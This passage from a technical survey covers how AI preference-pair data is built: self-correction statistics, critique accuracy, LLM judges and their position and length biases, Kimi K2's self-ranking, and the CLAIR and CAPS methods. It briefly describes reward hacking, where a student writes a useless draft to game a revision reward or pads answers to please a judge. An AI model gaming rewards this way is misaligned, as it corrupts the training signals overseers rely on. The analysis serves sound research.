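A rise in accuracy can hide a lot of bad pairs. Let *A* be the share of drafts that are correct, *H* the share of correct drafts that revision spoils, and *R* the share of wrong drafts that it repairs. Zhang expresses the change in accuracy as (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*. For preference pairs, the same three quantities give a more useful number, the share of wrong labels among the pairs in which one answer is correct and the other isn't:

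$$\text{share of wrong labels} = \frac{AH}{AH + (1-A)R}$$

Suppose revision spoils 3% of correct drafts and repairs 30% of wrong ones, and the revision is always labelled as better. Consider the pairs in which revision changes whether the answer is correct. If the student gets 40% of its drafts right, about 6% of these pairs are labelled wrongly. If it gets 90% right, 47% are, although the reviser is no worse, because there are more correct drafts to spoil and far fewer wrong ones to repair. The results from *MatSciBench* fit this pattern, since self-correction lowered scores by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. Critique and revision therefore work best on prompts that the student often gets wrong.

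*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives similar counts for five newer models. The first three rows of the table below use Zhang's counts, and the last three use Stav's. The final column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Task | Wrong to right (% of questions) | Right to wrong (% of questions) | Wrong labels among these pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
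| Llama-3.1-8B | School arithmetic | 28.9 | 3.3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | School arithmetic | 9.9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reading comprehension | 3.7 | 4.9 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logical formulas | 17.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multiple-choice reasoning | 12.8 | 13.3 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert-level questions | 10.6 | 9.3 | 47 |

The task seems to matter more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed a correct answer to a wrong one on logical formulas, where the task is to find true or false values that satisfy every condition. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. On multiple-choice reasoning, the same model's revisions were about as good as a coin toss. Across the parts of one reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found that self-correction helped more where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65, with two models rating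 how checkable each part was). They didn't test long-form writing, which many preference pairs involve.

Better models haven't removed the problem, partly because they leave fewer errors to repair. Nearly half of the changes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong reasoning model, made on expert-level questions were for the worse. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a smaller reasoning model in Zhang's study, got 92% of its arithmetic drafts right, then corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong. This result may understate the model's ability, because about half of its drafts hit a limit on reasoning length. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer harmful changes.

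The wording of the revision instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision instructions on reading comprehension, with the same drafts each time. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while pressing the model to change its answer turned more correct answers into wrong ones without a matching increase in corrected ones.

### How often critiques are right

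All of this evidence judges a critique by the revision that follows. Only a few studies have marked the critiques themselves.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to advise coding agents, which are models that work through software problems over many steps. These student models learned to imitate critiques by a teacher, Claude Opus 4.6. In a sample of 132 critiques, 67% of the teacher's were correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. Of the student's critiques, 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

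The gap between 67% and 29% is too wide to be due to chance. Even if each model supplied only half of the 132 critiques, the margin of error on each figure would be about 11 points. But another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, graded the critiques, so the figures are only as reliable as its judgment. They also don't measure how many faults the critics missed. All the critiques concerned coding work in progress, so the rates may not apply to critiques of other things, such as an answer's tone or honesty.

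Vague advice was still useful in that setting. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the coding agents, solved 20.4% of a set of real software issues on its own, 31.2% with advice from a small fine-tuned critic, and 16.8% with advice from the same critic before fine-tuning. A larger critic that hadn't been fine-tuned made the same complaint, that the agent hadn't verified its work, in 330 of its 354 interventions. When a critic nearly always makes the same complaint, the complaint probably depends little on the answer, and a developer can detect this by counting how often each complaint appears.

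*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports somewhat better critiques in mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter teacher read a smaller student's wrong solutions, cut off at various points, and listed the errors. A judge model that had the reference answer accepted between 73% and 81% of the listed errors as real, depending on how well the teacher could still solve the problem from the cutoff. Every solution in the test was wrong, so these figures don't show how often the teacher would invent faults in a correct one.

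The same teacher did much worse when it had to continue the student's work instead of criticising it. It solved 82% of the problems when it started from scratch, but when it took over late in the student's text, it reached the right answer only 29% of the time and repeated the student's wrong answer 35% of the time. So it's safer to ask for a critique as a separate step than to rely on a model to correct an error while continuing the text.

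The project then trained students on rewrites guided by the teacher's critique and the reference answer. Hiding the answer from the student lowered the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 0.85 points, while hiding the critique lowered it by 5.9. Each variant had only one training run, but the second effect is large. Critiques seem to matter much more in mathematics than in Bai and colleagues' work on harmful answers, where large models did about as well without them.

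### Reflect-Reasoning

A developer can give the student credit for a revision only when it is better than the draft, instead of assuming that it is. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to critique and revise within a single response. The model receives a list of principles with the prompt and writes a draft. It then considers whether the draft could follow the principles better and chooses KEEP or REVISE. If it chooses KEEP, the draft is the final answer; otherwise, it writes a critique and a new version.

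The student first learns the format by imitating examples. It writes the drafts in these examples, and GPT-4.1 supplies the decisions, critiques and revisions. In two thirds of the examples, the decision is REVISE. Then, during reinforcement learning, the student answers each prompt four times, and a judge model makes two comparisons for each response.

The judge compares the revision with the student's own draft, and the student gains reward if the revision wins. If this were the only reward, the student could cheat by writing a useless draft, such as "I don't know", and then an ordinary answer. The judge therefore also compares the draft with an answer to the same prompt from a frozen copy of the original model. The student loses reward if the draft loses this comparison, and gets a bonus if the draft wins and the revision also beats the draft. Smaller parts of the reward depend on format,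 length and how the four final answers rank against each other.

In the comparison between revision and draft, a win counts as +1, a loss usually as −0.3, and KEEP as 0. On this part of the reward, ignoring ties, revising scores better on average than keeping the draft whenever the revision has more than about a 23% chance of winning. An option to keep the draft doesn't protect good drafts if the reward penalizes needless revisions too lightly. The small penalty may help explain why KEEP became rare. The four trained models with published rates revised between 91% and 100% of their drafts, though many of the test prompts were chosen to provoke poor answers.

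Bell and colleagues also trained a model, Olmo-3-7B, with their own version of Constitutional AI, which used one round of revision followed by DPO. On principles that neither model had seen in training, a judge preferred the Reflect-Reasoning answers to the Constitutional AI model's 77% of the time. The result was nearly the same whether or not the Constitutional AI model received the principles in its instructions. On financial questions with the principles supplied, the judge preferred the Reflect-Reasoning answers only 59% of the time.

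These results depend on the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. To check its judgments, Bell and colleagues recruited 162 people, who each made five comparisons. For unseen principles, the judge agreed with the majority of participants in 96.6% of cases when Reflect-Reasoning was compared with the untrained model's plain answer. When it was compared with the untrained model prompted to critique and revise, agreement fell to 60.7%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. People found these cases hard too, and on average matched the majority of the other participants 66% of the time. They still preferred Reflect-Reasoning 77% of the time, compared with 84% for the judge, so the judge was probably right that Reflect-Reasoning was better but overstated how much better.

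Nobody checked the comparison with Constitutional AI against human opinion, and length may have influenced it. The Reflect-Reasoning answers averaged 381 tokens (words or parts of words), about twice as many as the Constitutional AI answers. The judge's instructions warned against rewarding length, but length may still have helped Olmo-3-7B in particular. The trained model beat its prompted, untrained version 67% of the time overall, but only 45% of the time when both had revised and the trained model's answer was the same length or shorter. That 45% comes from 62 comparisons, and two other models kept their advantage in the same test. Judging revisions against drafts is sound, but the margin over Constitutional AI is uncertain.

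### Checking pairs before training

Someone making preference pairs can use these comparisons without the reinforcement learning. Unlike a live assistant, they can also generate both answers, compare them and discard the pair.

The critic should be free to answer "no change", in which case there is no pair to store. Tracking how often it does so can help identify a critic that revises too rarely or too often. In Zhang's study, OLMo-3-7B changed none of its arithmetic answers when given this choice, although about 60% of them were wrong. In a word game used by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about 99% of its clues and scored worse. A small test set of sound answers and answers with planted errors will show whether a critic has either problem before it processes thousands of drafts.

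When the critic asks for a change, a judge should compare the revision with the draft without knowing which is which. The judge sees the prompt, the principle and the two answers, but not the critique, because the critique gives reasons to prefer the revision. Since judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the developer runs the comparison again with the order swapped and keeps the pair only if the revision wins both times. The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the reviser, because models tend to favour their own writing.

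A blind judge can still miss a wrong date or a broken calculation, so tools should check whatever they can. Tests can check code, a calculator can redo the arithmetic, and a search can confirm names and dates. These checks should apply to the whole revision, including the parts the critique didn't cover, because a reviser can damage a sentence that was fine. If a revision fails, it is simplest to discard the pair. Swapping the labels is reasonable only when the tool shows that the draft was right and the revision wrong.

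To find out how well the filter works, people need to read a random sample of pairs from before and after filtering. With 200 pairs and an error rate around 15%, the estimated rate is accurate to within about five percentage points.

Suppose that 15% of revisions are worse than their drafts, and that the check removes two thirds of these bad pairs but also 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, it removes 100 of the 150 bad pairs and 85 of the 850 good ones. Of the 815 pairs left, 50 have the wrong label. The error rate falls from 15% to about 6%, but nearly a fifth of the data is lost. If the judge misses the same kinds of errors as the critic and catches only a third of the bad pairs, about 12% of the remaining labels are wrong.

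## Making pairs by asking a model to choose

A judge that can compare a revision with its draft can also compare unrevised answers. To make pairs this way, a developer samples several answers to a prompt, asks a judge to score or compare them, and stores a winner and a loser. Here the judge supplies the label, so its errors become labeling errors in the data.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe a simple version of the procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their judge was PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. For one task, the prompt contained an instruction, a Reddit post and two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and ended with "Preferred Summary=". As in Constitutional AI, the label came from the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to one (for example, 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second).

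### Where the answers come from

Two answers sampled from the student are often so alike that the judge is close to guessing. Sampling eight answers and keeping the ones the judge scores highest and lowest gives a clearer contrast. But the top-scoring answer may be the one the judge overrated most, and this becomes more likely as the number of answers grows.

Answers from different models vary more. UltraFeedback, a dataset that Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, made this approach routine. They collected about 64,000 prompts and got four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique with an overall score. When Hugging Face used the dataset to train Zephyr-7B with DPO, it took the answer with the highest overall score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from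 the other three.

Some of the overall scores were wrong. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, noticed answers that had a score of 10 out of 10 but a scathing critique. It built new pairs from the average of the four separate ratings, and the dataset's creators later corrected the overall scores. Stored critiques are useful even if no model trains on them, because a developer can search for critiques that contradict their scores.

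*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which used UltraFeedback's prompts to train a model, lists TruthfulQA as one of their sources. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a model trained on UltraFeedback had already seen some of the test questions. Later versions of the dataset omit these questions.

### Scores or comparisons

Scoring eight answers takes eight calls to the judge, whereas comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A score also lets the developer set a minimum standard for the chosen answer. However, judges often give several answers the same whole-number score. Lee and colleagues avoided this by averaging the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the answer scores 7.1.

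The argument for comparison is that choosing the better of two answers is easier than scoring one answer out of 10. In SERL, a model writes several answers, compares every pair several times, and ranks the answers by how often they win. This still works when the model contradicts itself. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three answers tie.

Experiments haven't settled whether it is better to have a model choose between answers or score them one at a time. When Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SERL, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. An earlier method, in which the model scores its answers one at a time, lowered it to 51.3%. But the earlier method also trained on stored pairs instead of fresh answers, and they left out the initial fine-tuning from its original design.

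Lee and colleagues found that scores worked better than comparisons. They trained one model with the judge's scores as the reward, and another with a reward model that had learned from the same judge's comparisons. People preferred the first model's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using scores either, because the judge scored each new answer directly, while the reward model had learned only from older answers and may have become less accurate as the student changed.

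A developer can combine the two methods by using scores to throw out unacceptable answers and comparisons to rank the rest.

### What to tell the judge

The instruction can be as short as "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". Lee and colleagues compared this with a page of directions that defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The detailed version raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries, but changed it by less than a percentage point on helpfulness (67.8% to 67.6%) and harmlessness (69.4% to 70.1%).

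Two worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness to 72.1% with the short instruction, but eight examples lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8% with the detailed instruction. The researchers suggest that the judge could already do the task and that the examples interfered.

So detailed criteria may not make a capable judge much more accurate. Their main use is to tell the judge which kind of "better" the developer wants. No general instruction would lead a judge to mark down an answer for opening with "Good question!", but a written rule can. (A rubric brings its own errors, since an answer can appear to meet a criterion without doing so.)

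The wording also needs to match how the developer stores the result. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues asked the judge to pick the *more harmful* answer, although the prompt still ended with "Preferred Response=". Anyone who reuses that prompt has to reverse the judge's choice before training, or every label will be backwards.

### Does a critique before the verdict help?

A judge might do better if it discusses the two answers before choosing. To test this, Lee and colleagues first asked PaLM 2 to explain which answer was better, then added the explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. The table shows how often the verdict matched the human label.

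| Instruction | Output | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Verdict alone | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short | Critique first | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | Verdict alone | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed | Critique first | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

Writing a critique first helped by at most 1.4 points and never hurt. With 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so even the largest gain is modest. Most of the benefit disappeared with the detailed instruction.

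A small improvement in the labels might still matter after training. The researchers trained one model on labels from the short instruction without a critique, and another on labels from the detailed instruction with a critique. People preferred the second model's summaries to the first's 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. Because both the instruction and the critique changed, the experiment doesn't show which one helped. Yet the second model's reward model agreed with human labels less often than the first's (74.2% against 77.9%).

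One reason critiques help so little may be that they only justify a choice the judge has already made. In an example from the same paper, PaLM 2 compares two summaries of a text in which a man says he feels insecure because his girlfriend is about to start college. Its explanation opens with "Summary 2 is better" and then gives reasons. One of them is that the first summary says the girlfriend has graduated, but that summary mentions her "lack of college graduation". Because a language model writes from left to right, these reasons could not have influenced the opening verdict. They could only make the judge more confident in its final answer.

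When the prompt included a worked example, PaLM 2 rated each summary on four qualities before choosing and didn't make the false claim. But adding the example slightly lowered agreement across the whole test, from 78.0% to 77.4%, so an orderly critique can look more trustworthy without leading to better labels.

The order of the output fields matters for the same reason. A judge prompt in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) asks for the verdict first, then a one-sentence explanation, then an exact quotation of any step that broke the criterion. An explanation written after the verdict can't improve it, but the quotation is still useful because a program can check that it appears in the text. The order probably matters less for reasoning models, which work through the problem before they write the fields. PaLM 2 was not a reasoning model, so the small gains in the table may not hold for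 current judges.

*Reward Engine* (2026) cites earlier work on revising answers in which simply prompting the model again could explain the gains credited to critique. A fair test of a judge that writes critiques should therefore include a control in which the judge gets a second attempt without a critique.

### Judges trained to write principles and critiques

PaLM 2 wrote critiques without any special training in judging. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), by researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, describes self-principled critique tuning, which trains a judge to write its own criteria as well as its critiques. Given a prompt and some answers, the judge writes principles suited to that prompt, criticises each answer against them, and scores each from 1 to 10.

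The judge first learns by imitating sampled critiques whose scores agree with known preferences. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the right answer highest. This reward depends only on the scores, so a poor critique that happens to score the right answer highest gets the same reward as a good one.

The resulting 27-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the answer known to be better. Without the principles, its average was about two points lower. Combining 32 sets of principles and critiques for each question raised the average to 71.0%, and using a second model to filter out poor sets raised it to 72.8%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o.

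Sampling more critiques doesn't help every judge. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 explanations per comparison, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with larger drops when the sampling was more random. They suspect that random sampling produced worse explanations. DeepSeek's judge did benefit from more critiques, perhaps because it had been trained on sampled ones.

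Two projects from 2026 try to reward the critique itself. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a separate model reads the task and both answers and lists one to five points that a good comparison should address. A verifier then labels how the judge's critique deals with each point, and a program turns these labels into a score. The verifier isn't given the judge's final choice, so it can't credit a critique just for reaching the right verdict. The judge can then use the verifier's comments on its critique to write a new critique and verdict.

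*ConsistRM* (2026) trains judges without human feedback by rewarding critiques that are consistent with one another. When the researchers instead rewarded the judge for being confident in each word it wrote, it became more confident in wrong answers, its critiques grew alike and its performance dropped. SERL rewards its judge for verdicts that agree with the overall ranking. Because both methods reward consistency, they can also reward a steady bias, such as always preferring the longer answer.

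### Position bias and soft labels

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the order of the answers sways a judge. They showed PaLM 2 each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted how often it chose the same position both times, which meant it had picked a different summary each time.

| Judge | Same position both times (%) | Position it usually favoured in these cases | Agreement with human labels (%) |
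|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18 | First (94%) | 78.0 |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21 | Second (91%) | 73.8 |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56 | Second (99%) | 62.7 |

For more than half the pairs, the smallest model chose whichever summary came second in both orders. The direction of this bias also differed between models in the same family, so a developer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and average the probabilities. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The average is 0.6, a mild preference for A. A hard label, which records only the winner, would mislead if it came from one order alone, because A wins clearly in the first order and B wins in the second.

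By the same figures, A has an advantage of about 0.5 over B on the log-odds scale that Bradley-Terry uses, while coming first adds about 0.9. In this example, position bias affects the judge's choice more than the difference between the answers does.

Both probabilities are worth storing as well as the average, because the average can be 0.5 for different reasons. If a judge gives A 0.95 in first place and 0.05 in second place, its choice depends almost entirely on the order, whereas a judge that gives 0.5 both times favors neither answer. Asking twice doubles the cost, but Lee and colleagues still estimated it at $0.06 per label at 2023 prices, against $0.67 for a human label.

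The average of 0.6 is a soft label, and the developer can either keep it, as Bai and colleagues did, or round it to a win for A. Standard DPO needs a winner and a loser, but a developer can adapt the loss by counting the pair as 60% a win for A and 40% a win for B:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.6\,\log \sigma(m) - 0.4\,\log \sigma(-m), \qquad m = \beta\,[d(A) - d(B)]$$

This loss is lowest when σ(*m*) is 0.6, which means a margin of about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the two log-ratios then differ by about 4, and pushing them further apart would raise the loss. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even though the judge only slightly favoured A.

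A soft label is reliable only if the judge's confidence is, though, and a judge that assigns a probability of 0.9 isn't necessarily right 90% of the time. Reasoning before the verdict can also push the probability close to 1, as it did in Constitutional AI.

### Ties and pairs where both answers fail

When two answers are equally good, a judge that has to choose will label the pair according to position, length or chance. Lee and colleagues found that so many answers about harmful topics were equally safe that ranking them made little sense, and their human evaluators rated each answer separately instead.

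The simplest solution is to let the judge declare a tie. The judge in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) returns 1 if the revised answer is better, 0 if it is worse and 0.5 if the two are roughly equal. A reward model can learn from a 0.5 that the two scores should be close. For DPO, it is usually better to drop tied pairs.

The developer also needs an absolute grade for each answer to catch pairs in which both are bad. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) used such grades in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, though the grades came from human experts in Islamic ethics and law rather than a model. For each prompt, the experts marked answers from three models as great, acceptable or unacceptable. They dropped the prompt if no answer was unacceptable. Otherwise, they wrote, edited or approved a good answer and paired it with the unacceptable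 ones, so no pair had a bad answer as its winner.

The benefit of training on these pairs is unclear. After the student had learned to imitate the good answers, Sencar and colleagues trained it further on about 5,400 pairs. In a blind test on 150 prompts, experts preferred the further-trained model 28.0% of the time and the earlier one 20.9% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Imitation had made a much larger difference, with 51.3% of judgments in its favour and 14.4% against. The pairs may have added little because the student had already learned from answers of this kind.

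### Kimi K2's ranking of its own answers

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a widely used open model with about a trillion parameters, partly by having it judge its own answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), programs could check the answers to many training tasks, such as mathematics and coding. For tasks that programs could not check, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 ranked its own answers, a method the report calls a self-critique rubric reward.

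1. Before reinforcement learning begins, K2 learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets, so its first judgments rely on labels from elsewhere.
2. K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
3. Acting as critic, K2 compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them all.
4. The ranking determines the reward, and training makes answers with above-average reward more likely.

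K2 learns from these rankings directly through reinforcement learning. Someone who wanted preference pairs could run the first three steps and store the highest- and lowest-ranked answers.

The rubrics come in three groups. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone. A second group, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbids opening praise and sentences that explain why the answer is good. Human annotators wrote the third group for particular kinds of instruction. The critic can weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgement of what makes a good answer. According to the report, the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is uncertain, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong".

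As K2 improves, its answers change, and an old critic may judge them badly. Moonshot therefore keeps training the critic on K2's latest answers to tasks that a program can check, so the critic is regularly corrected by reliable marks that don't depend on its own judgment. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgment of creative writing as well, but its report presents no test of that claim. Training on tasks with checkable answers may not help the critic much when it has to compare two poems.

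*Reward Engine* takes nearly the opposite approach to keeping a judge reliable. It tests the judge on counterexamples, repairs it, checks that it still handles earlier cases correctly, and then freezes it while it is in use. A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout, but it can't adapt to new kinds of answers. For a stored set of preference pairs, a sensible compromise is to freeze the judge within each batch and test it again before the next.

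In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. This result reflects all of K2's training, so it doesn't show how much the self-ranking contributed.

Moonshot expanded the approach in its next major model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes critique-writing judges for coding, search and the production of documents and other artifacts, as well as for chat. Where a program can check the result, the judges supplement that check, for example by grading whether an answer has the right amount of detail or a web page looks good. Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the student can't raise its score just by learning the quirks of one.

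## Controlling what separates the two answers

Suppose someone asks whether vitamin C prevents colds, and one answer is a single confident sentence. The other cites two clinical trials, explains clearly what they found, and runs to three paragraphs. A judge prefers the second answer because of its sources, and the label is right. But that answer is also clearer and longer, so the student could learn to cite sources, to explain things well, or to write more. The pair is confounded because the answers differ in other ways besides the one the developer cares about. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) opens with much the same example and calls the problem attribution ambiguity.

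Training combines thousands of pairs, so the student tends to learn whatever difference most consistently separates chosen from rejected answers. If 60% of the chosen answers cite better sources than the rejected ones but 90% are longer, writing longer answers lowers the loss more reliably than citing better sources does.

A small but consistent difference between the two answers can greatly change a student model's behavior. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers with different numbers of bold section headings, then counted the headings it wrote for new prompts.

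| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The student that learned to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading. It kept adding headings because the chosen answers had more than the rejected ones. It can't have been copying the chosen answers, since they had fewer headings than it already wrote. In the same way, chosen answers that are only slightly longer than the rejected ones could push a student towards very long answers.

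### CLAIR and minimal revisions

One remedy is to make the two answers identical except where the chosen one is better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) seems to report the first controlled test of this idea. In its method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), a student model answers a prompt and a stronger teacher model edits the answer. The edited version becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

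Their student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and their teacher was GPT-4-turbo. The prompt tells the teacher to "minimally improve a student's answer" so that it is clearer, more correct and more engaging. The teacher first reasons about what to improve. It then writes the revision, in which it has to copy every part it doesn't correct and may not hint that the text is a revision. The researchers discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts.

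Three other datasets, built from the same prompts, served as comparisons. For the first, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two samples from the student. The second used answers from other models that a judge had already scored for UltraFeedback. For the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer, which automatically counted as better than the student's.

The table shows how similar the two answers in each dataset were and how much the student improved on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Similarity is the number of words the two answers share divided by the number that appear in either.

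| Dataset | Shared words (%) | Gain with DPO (points) | Gain with APO-zero (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11 | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Student's own samples, judged | 39.06 | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18.05 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Teacher's fresh answer preferred | 24.35 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

APO-zero is an alternative loss from the same paper. DPO considers only the difference between the two log-ratios, while APO-zero treats each answer separately:

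$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_l)\big)$$

The first term falls only when the chosen answer becomes more likely, and the second only when the rejected answer becomes less likely. This discourages likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer's probability drops, as can happen under DPO.

The best evidence for minimal revision comes from comparing the first and last rows. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both datasets and the student wrote the rejected ones, yet CLAIR beat the fresh answers by more than five points under DPO and more than nine under APO-zero. The fresh answers were good enough that a student that only imitated them gained 2.45 points. The damage came from contrasting them with the student's own answers, which differed in style, structure and length as well as quality.

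CLAIR's advantage over judged samples is much less certain. Under plain DPO, judged samples produced a gain of 4.00 points and CLAIR a gain of 0.55. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the best gain was 7.63 points with judged samples and 5.08 with CLAIR. CLAIR's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best of 18 checkpoints from one training run, and the average gain over those checkpoints was 2.93. The benchmark used for that headline figure has 988 questions, so each score has a margin of error of around three points. On a later version of the benchmark with different questions, the best CLAIR checkpoint gained 5.95 points and the best one from judged samples gained 5.35. About half of CLAIR's net gain on the first version came from trivia questions, while its accuracy on questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

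Displacement may explain the poor result under DPO, since Razin and colleagues linked it to pairs of similar answers, which CLAIR makes on purpose. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tried APO-down, a loss that deliberately lowers the probability of both answers. With CLAIR pairs, even its best checkpoint scored lower than the model had before training. So anyone who trains on minimal revisions should use a loss that keeps the probability of the chosen answer from falling.

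CLAIR's revisions are also less minimal than the name suggests. A draft and its revision share 43% of their words, only four points more than two fresh samples from the student. The prompt asks for three improvements at once, and one of them, "more engaging", encourages padding. In the paper's example, the student miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table. The reviser corrects the count, then adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". DPO on CLAIR pairs lengthened the student's answers by 966 characters on average, compared with 341 for DPO on judged samples. A stricter prompt would name one fault and forbid additions. The researchers suggest telling the reviser not to increase the length.

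Word overlap measures how much two answers differ but not in what respect. Changing "is" to "isn't" barely affects it. (*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* cites the 43% as the overlap between the intended and the actual reason for a preference, which CLAIR never measured.)

### CAPS and the attribution ratio

In criterion-activated preference synthesis (CAPS), the developer leaves the answers unchanged and looks for pairs that differ in the intended way. The developer starts from a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and proceeds as follows.

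1. A model writes prompts for which the criterion should matter, usually ten per criterion.
2. Models of several sizes answer each prompt, 20 times in total.
3. Two judges score every answer from 1 to 10. One has the criterion and scores only how well the answer meets it. The other doesn't have the criterion and scores overall quality. Each judge scores the answer three times, and the middle score counts.
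4. A statistical test drops prompts for which meeting the criterion doesn't go with a better blind score.
5. A formula ranks the possible pairs for each remaining prompt.

The test in step 4 splits the answers into those that score above 7 on the criterion and those that score below 7. It then computes Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' average blind scores divided by the typical spread within a group. For example, if the answers that meet the criterion have blind scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9 and the others have 6, 7, 7 and 8, the averages differ by 1 and the spread is about 0.82, so *d* is about 1.2. CAPS keeps prompts with a *d* between 0.5 and 2. Below 0.5, the criterion makes little difference, as when a rule about citing legal sources is applied to a request for a story. Above 2, the difference is often too obvious to teach much, for example when one group of answers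 is in the wrong language.

The ranking in step 5 uses the attribution ratio. Let Δ_A be the gap between two answers on the criterion and Δ_B the gap in overall quality:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

If the chosen answer leads by 4 points on the criterion and by 2 overall, the ratio is 4/4, or 1. If it leads by 3 on the criterion and by 6 overall, the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5, and something other than the criterion must account for much of the overall lead. CAPS drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6. It also requires an overall gap between 1 and 5, so the second pair fails both tests. The chosen answer also needs a blind score of at least 6, so that it isn't just the better of two poor answers.

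CAPS multiplies the ratio by the overall gap and keeps the pairs with the highest results. The product equals the smaller of the two gaps, so a pair with gaps of 4 and 2 scores 2, and a pair with gaps of 4 and 4 scores 4. CAPS therefore prefers pairs in which one answer is much better on both counts.

That doesn't establish that the criterion caused the overall lead. In the vitamin C example, the second answer could lead by 4 points on citing sources and by 4 overall, with the overall lead due entirely to its being clearer. The ratio would still be 1, and the pair would pass. One of the paper's own examples, a prompt asking for several ways to say "thank you for your help", has this weakness. The chosen answer lists about ten distinct phrases and the rejected one lists five near-duplicates. The ratio is 1, but the chosen list is also about twice as long. The test in step 4 has a similar problem,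 since a larger model may cite more sources and also write better in other ways.

Even so, the training results are good. Wang and colleagues compared 20,000 CAPS pairs with 35,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human preference labels. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before training | HelpSteer3, 35,000 pairs | CAPS, 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 82.26 | 84.47 | 86.32 |
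| IFBench (instruction following) | 25.67 | 32.33 | 35.00 |
| AlpacaEval | 57.00 | 66.51 | 68.59 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.00 | 58.96 | 74.53 |

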